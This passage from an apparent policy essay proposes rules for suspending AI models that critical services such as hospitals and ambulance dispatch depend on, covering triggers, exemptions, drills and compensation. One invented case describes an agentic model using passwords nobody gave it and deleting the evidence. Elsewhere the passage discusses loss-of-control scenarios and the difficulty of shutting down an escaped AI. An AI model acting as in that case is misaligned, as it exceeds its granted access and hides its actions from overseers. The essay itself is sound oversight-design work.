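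The rule fails if no substitute will ever be ready. If going without the model would lead to two deaths a day indefinitely, and keeping it would lead to 0.5, permanently stopping its use in those services would be indefensible. The rule therefore needs an exception for saving lives, but not for avoiding lost revenue. Officials would have to justify the exception in writing, renew it every few days and set a deadline for building a substitute.

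Comparing the lives at stake can also favour a shutdown that does enormous damage. In the most serious cases of lost control of AI, Gruetzemacher would shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and accept catastrophic harm to prevent an existential disaster.

### Separating the two decisions

A supervisor who is not allowed to cite disruption can still get around the rule by understating the danger. This is harder if a safety body judges the danger and a different body manages continuity. The continuity body could draw on the existing regulators of hospitals, banks and utilities. Perez would require these institutions to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping water running. Rules for each sector would set the minimum.

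The body that stops models may do so too readily if its officials never answer for disruption, and the continuity body will ask for long exemptions if its officials answer for nothing else. Perez also warns that splitting the power to stop AI among several agencies makes coordination harder. The continuity body should therefore have only a short time, perhaps an hour, to make a proposal, and it should have no veto. If it proposed nothing, the developer's existing plan would take effect. Both bodies must also be able to work without the suspended model.

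### Deciding the triggers in advance

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices pass a preset level. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that exchanges choose this level in calm times to avoid setting it in a panic. AI developers' triggers for pausing are often vague, which is partly why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company only 25% for its pausing policy. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about emergency powers proposed in California and Congress in November 2026.

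ARI wants developers to specify in their published safety frameworks when they would have to stop. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they settled the dispute. The developer would then have little to gain from prolonging it.

A developer can avoid a fixed trigger by adjusting a model until it scores just under the limit, and any list of triggers will miss some dangers. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such rules only move officials' discretion into defining and measuring the trigger. A trigger would probably work better if it set a deadline for a decision instead of stopping the model automatically. Once a test result passed the limit, the safety body would have 24 hours to stop the model or publish its reasons for leaving it on. The safety body could still act on dangers that nobody had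 listed.

Perez proposes that when an organisation using a system supplies credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a set period. A hospital that reports a fault may lose its own tool, so it is more likely to report one if it expects to have time to switch.

### Exemptions that end by themselves

Vietnam gives existing healthcare systems an 18-month grace period, but Perez notes that the authority can request a suspension sooner if it finds a risk of serious harm. By contrast, some of the FDA's exemptions for drugs from banned factories have lasted for years.

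A suspended model would need much shorter limits. An exempt hospital might keep it for 72 hours, with at most two extensions of the same length. To get an extension, the hospital would have to show that it had tried its fallback and explain what went wrong. After nine days it would lose access unless the exception for lives applied.

Rules should account for officials failing to act. ARI's 72-hour limit protects developers from indefinite emergency orders, but a dangerous model would return to service if the government missed the deadline for going to court. If the time limit applied to an exemption from a suspension instead, a missed deadline would end the exemption and, with it, the danger.

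### Approving plans and testing them

A supervisor could require an approved continuity plan before a model serves critical users. The developer could still release the model to everyone else. Because the invented hospital buys from a software supplier, the rules would also have to bar both the supplier and the hospital from using a model without an approved plan for critical work.

Approval has drawbacks. An official who has approved a plan may be reluctant to admit later that it is poor, so different staff should run the drills. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the largest laboratories can most easily absorb the fixed costs of oversight. If smaller developers stopped serving hospitals, users would have fewer fallbacks. In the United States, *Governing AI R&D* (2025) warns that approval rules may face legal challenges over due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.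 Officials should therefore give reasons when they refuse a plan and allow the developer to appeal.

Suppose a developer has 400 critical users. The supervisor picks a date for the drill and 40 of the users to test, and warns those users but not the developer. The developer passes if at least 36 of them are still working an hour after the model is switched off, but only 30 are. Cutting off the hospitals as a penalty would cause the harm that the plan is supposed to prevent. The supervisor could instead bar the developer from taking on new critical users until it passes, much as American regulators restricted Wells Fargo's expansion over its living will.

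Drills are the best answer to the objection that developers will write plans that work only on paper. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine a popular idea of this kind, stopping an escaped AI by cutting off its electricity. They find that US officials could not lawfully do this fast enough. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to do it. A continuity plan has the same fault if it names a fallback but nobody has reserved the computers to run it. Even a good drill has limits, because an hour with 40 users cannot show whether the fallback would support all 400 for a month.

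### Charges and compensation

A developer should be charged for the harm that would remain after users switched to their fallbacks, because a charge on the number of users would punish it for being popular. At a rate of 1%, a service that would lose $2 million in a suspension would add $20,000 to the developer's bill. If the developer helped the service build a fallback that cut the loss to $200,000, the charge would fall to $2,000. The money should go into a continuity fund. If it paid for the supervisor's staff, the supervisor would lose income whenever users became less dependent.

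Compensating users could discourage them from preparing for a suspension. Suppose a hospital faces a 20% chance of a suspension each year. It would lose £100,000 if unprepared, or £40,000 with a tested fallback that costs £8,000 a year. The fallback reduces its expected loss by £12,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If compensation covers 80% of any loss, the fallback saves the hospital only £2,400 a year, which is less than it costs.

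The result changes if only hospitals that have passed a recent drill get the refund. An unprepared hospital then expects to lose £20,000 a year, while a prepared one expects to lose £9,600, including the cost of the fallback. Insurers do much the same, and Trout says their methods include leaving customers with part of the loss, setting prices by risk, monitoring customers and refusing to cover the careless.

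If the state paid the compensation, every suspension would cost it money, and officials would have another reason to delay ordering one. Developers could pay through the fund instead, with the state liable only if a court found the order unlawful. Officials would then have a financial reason to avoid unlawful orders, but not to avoid justified ones.

### Binding a developer by contract

Most of these rules need legislation, but *Who Can Say No?* proposes a way to start without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues first ask developers only to publish who can stop a system, who outside the company checks its decisions, and how long each model takes to build and to check. Next, a contract would place an independent team inside the company, with the same access as an employee and the power to halt certain actions. Participating developers would pay for these supervisors through a common fund, so that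 no company paid its own supervisors. A concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

Such a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want investors, insurers, cloud hosts and customers to make supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power. They expect this to bind companies willing to cooperate, but think the rest will need a law. New York's banks set a precedent when they supervised one another through their clearing house, which inspected members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. Legislation later took over this role.

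The condition on computing power could harm dependent users, because a cloud host that withdrew every machine from a developer for leaving the scheme would also cut off the hospital. The contract could require the host to withdraw the computers used for training first and keep serving critical users for a limited time. The proposed stop powers cover starting large training runs, releasing highly capable models and letting agents work outside a sandbox, so they might not cover a fault in a chatbot released last year.

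The paper's best idea for dealing with forbearance is to record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act. Switzerland's supervisor raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power. A record of each decision to wait would have let others challenge those decisions earlier. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in such records, but the argument doesn't depend on their tools.

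### Would officials suspend models too readily?

Disruption discourages unjustified suspensions as well as justified ones. If suspensions caused no disruption, officials might order them on weak evidence or to punish a company. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observed that the June order worked immediately, with no administrative process or time for litigation, and predicted that the government would be tempted to use the power again. Stopping AI could also be popular. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused.

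The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the danger is real. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three disputed actions. Anthropic had no proper chance to respond before the government acted.

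A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel measure under a different rule. It found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both cases concerned government business rather than a safety suspension. But a rule requiring written reasons when an order is issued would have made it harder to justify the order afterwards.

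Evidence standards help too, such as ARI's requirement of substantial evidence of severe harm. Review also needs a fixed deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that in April the Washington court promised to work quickly because Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm. The court scheduled arguments for 19 May but did not rule until 25 September. Rules could instead give a judge seven days to decide whether the evidence justifies keeping a model suspended until a full hearing.

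These safeguards would not stop a government determined to abuse its power. Keeping suspensions disruptive is still a poor alternative, because it protects developers according to how many people depend on them, whether or not their models are safe.

### Other ways the rules could go wrong

Protected users may have less reason to spread their work among providers. After the June suspension, TechRound reported that many companies were reviewing their dependence on a single AI provider. Fewer would probably have done so if every request had passed smoothly to an older Claude model. The fund could require critical users to also test another company's model before they qualified for compensation, and could pay for the test at small hospitals that could not afford it.

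Companies will also lobby to be listed as critical if listing brings priority or exemptions. A bank might argue that its marketing chatbot is essential. The list should therefore cover particular services, not whole companies, and each entry should expire after a year. Listed users would have to take part in drills, which would discourage some from seeking a listing. Being declared essential carries risks for developers too. The Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the company's restrictions, days before calling Anthropic a security risk.

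Published plans could help attackers find the hospital with the weakest fallback. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that even a public chart of who holds which powers shows outsiders where to apply pressure. They would publish the fact that a decision was made and its outcome, but leave the evidence with the supervisor. For a continuity plan, the public could see the date of the last drill, the share of users who kept working and the deadline for fixing faults. The users' names and fallbacks would stay secret.

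### Two cases under one set of rules

A combined set of rules could work like this:

1. When a trigger is met, the safety body has 24 hours to act or publish its reasons for not acting. It considers only the danger.
2. The continuity body has an hour to adjust how a stop happens, but cannot veto it.
3. Exemptions last 72 hours and end after nine days. They are available only if they add little danger or lives are at stake.
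4. A stop order includes reasons and conditions for reopening. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and a judge rules within seven days.
5. A model may serve critical users only under an approved plan. A developer that fails a drill cannot add more of them until it passes.
6. Developers pay a charge on the harm that fallbacks would leave. The fund compensates only users who have passed a recent drill.

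In the first invented case, 50,000 businesses and 400 critical users rely on a year-old model. A researcher finds a prompt that makes it write convincing scam emails, which several rival models will write without a special prompt. The flaw adds little danger, so the safety body does not order a stop and publishes its reasons. It gives the developer five days to block the requests. To check that users' dependence did not sway its decision, the body records whether it would have decided the same way about an equally dangerous model that nobody relied on.

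The developer can meanwhile cut off accounts that exploit the flaw. Tools for such narrow stops already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account. The hospital's referral tool keeps running. The new filter may refuse a few harmless letters, and the supplier sends those to an older model. If the developer misses the deadline, it must switch off email writing for everyone, but the hospital could still sort its letters.

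The second case involves a model that runs agents for 300 critical users. Logs from three customers show that it has used passwords nobody gave it and deleted the evidence. The safety body orders a stop that evening. The older version has not passed the relevant tests, so it cannot serve as the fallback. Within an hour, 260 users have switched to another provider. Another 38 rely on staff, including the invented hospital, where staff use the agent's log to finish rebooking patients.

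The remaining two are ambulance services that use the model to rank calls and don't have enough dispatchers to work without it. The continuity body asks for an exemption because lives are at stake. The safety body grants 12 hours but removes all the model's tools and passwords, so it can only suggest a ranking and a dispatcher decides. Neighbouring services send staff, and the exemption expires the next morning. If the logs had contained false answers from the model, the safety body should have refused, because the model's rankings might have caused more deaths than they prevented.

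On the third day, the government asks a court to extend the order and submits the logs as evidence. The developer has changed the stolen passwords and wants to restart. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original danger, so the model stays off until the developer has found the cause and outside testers can no longer reproduce the behaviour.

The fund then compensates the users who passed their drills. The two ambulance services failed theirs, so they get nothing. That is hard on the towns that pay for them, but if the fund paid the services anyway, the other 298 users would have less reason to prepare.
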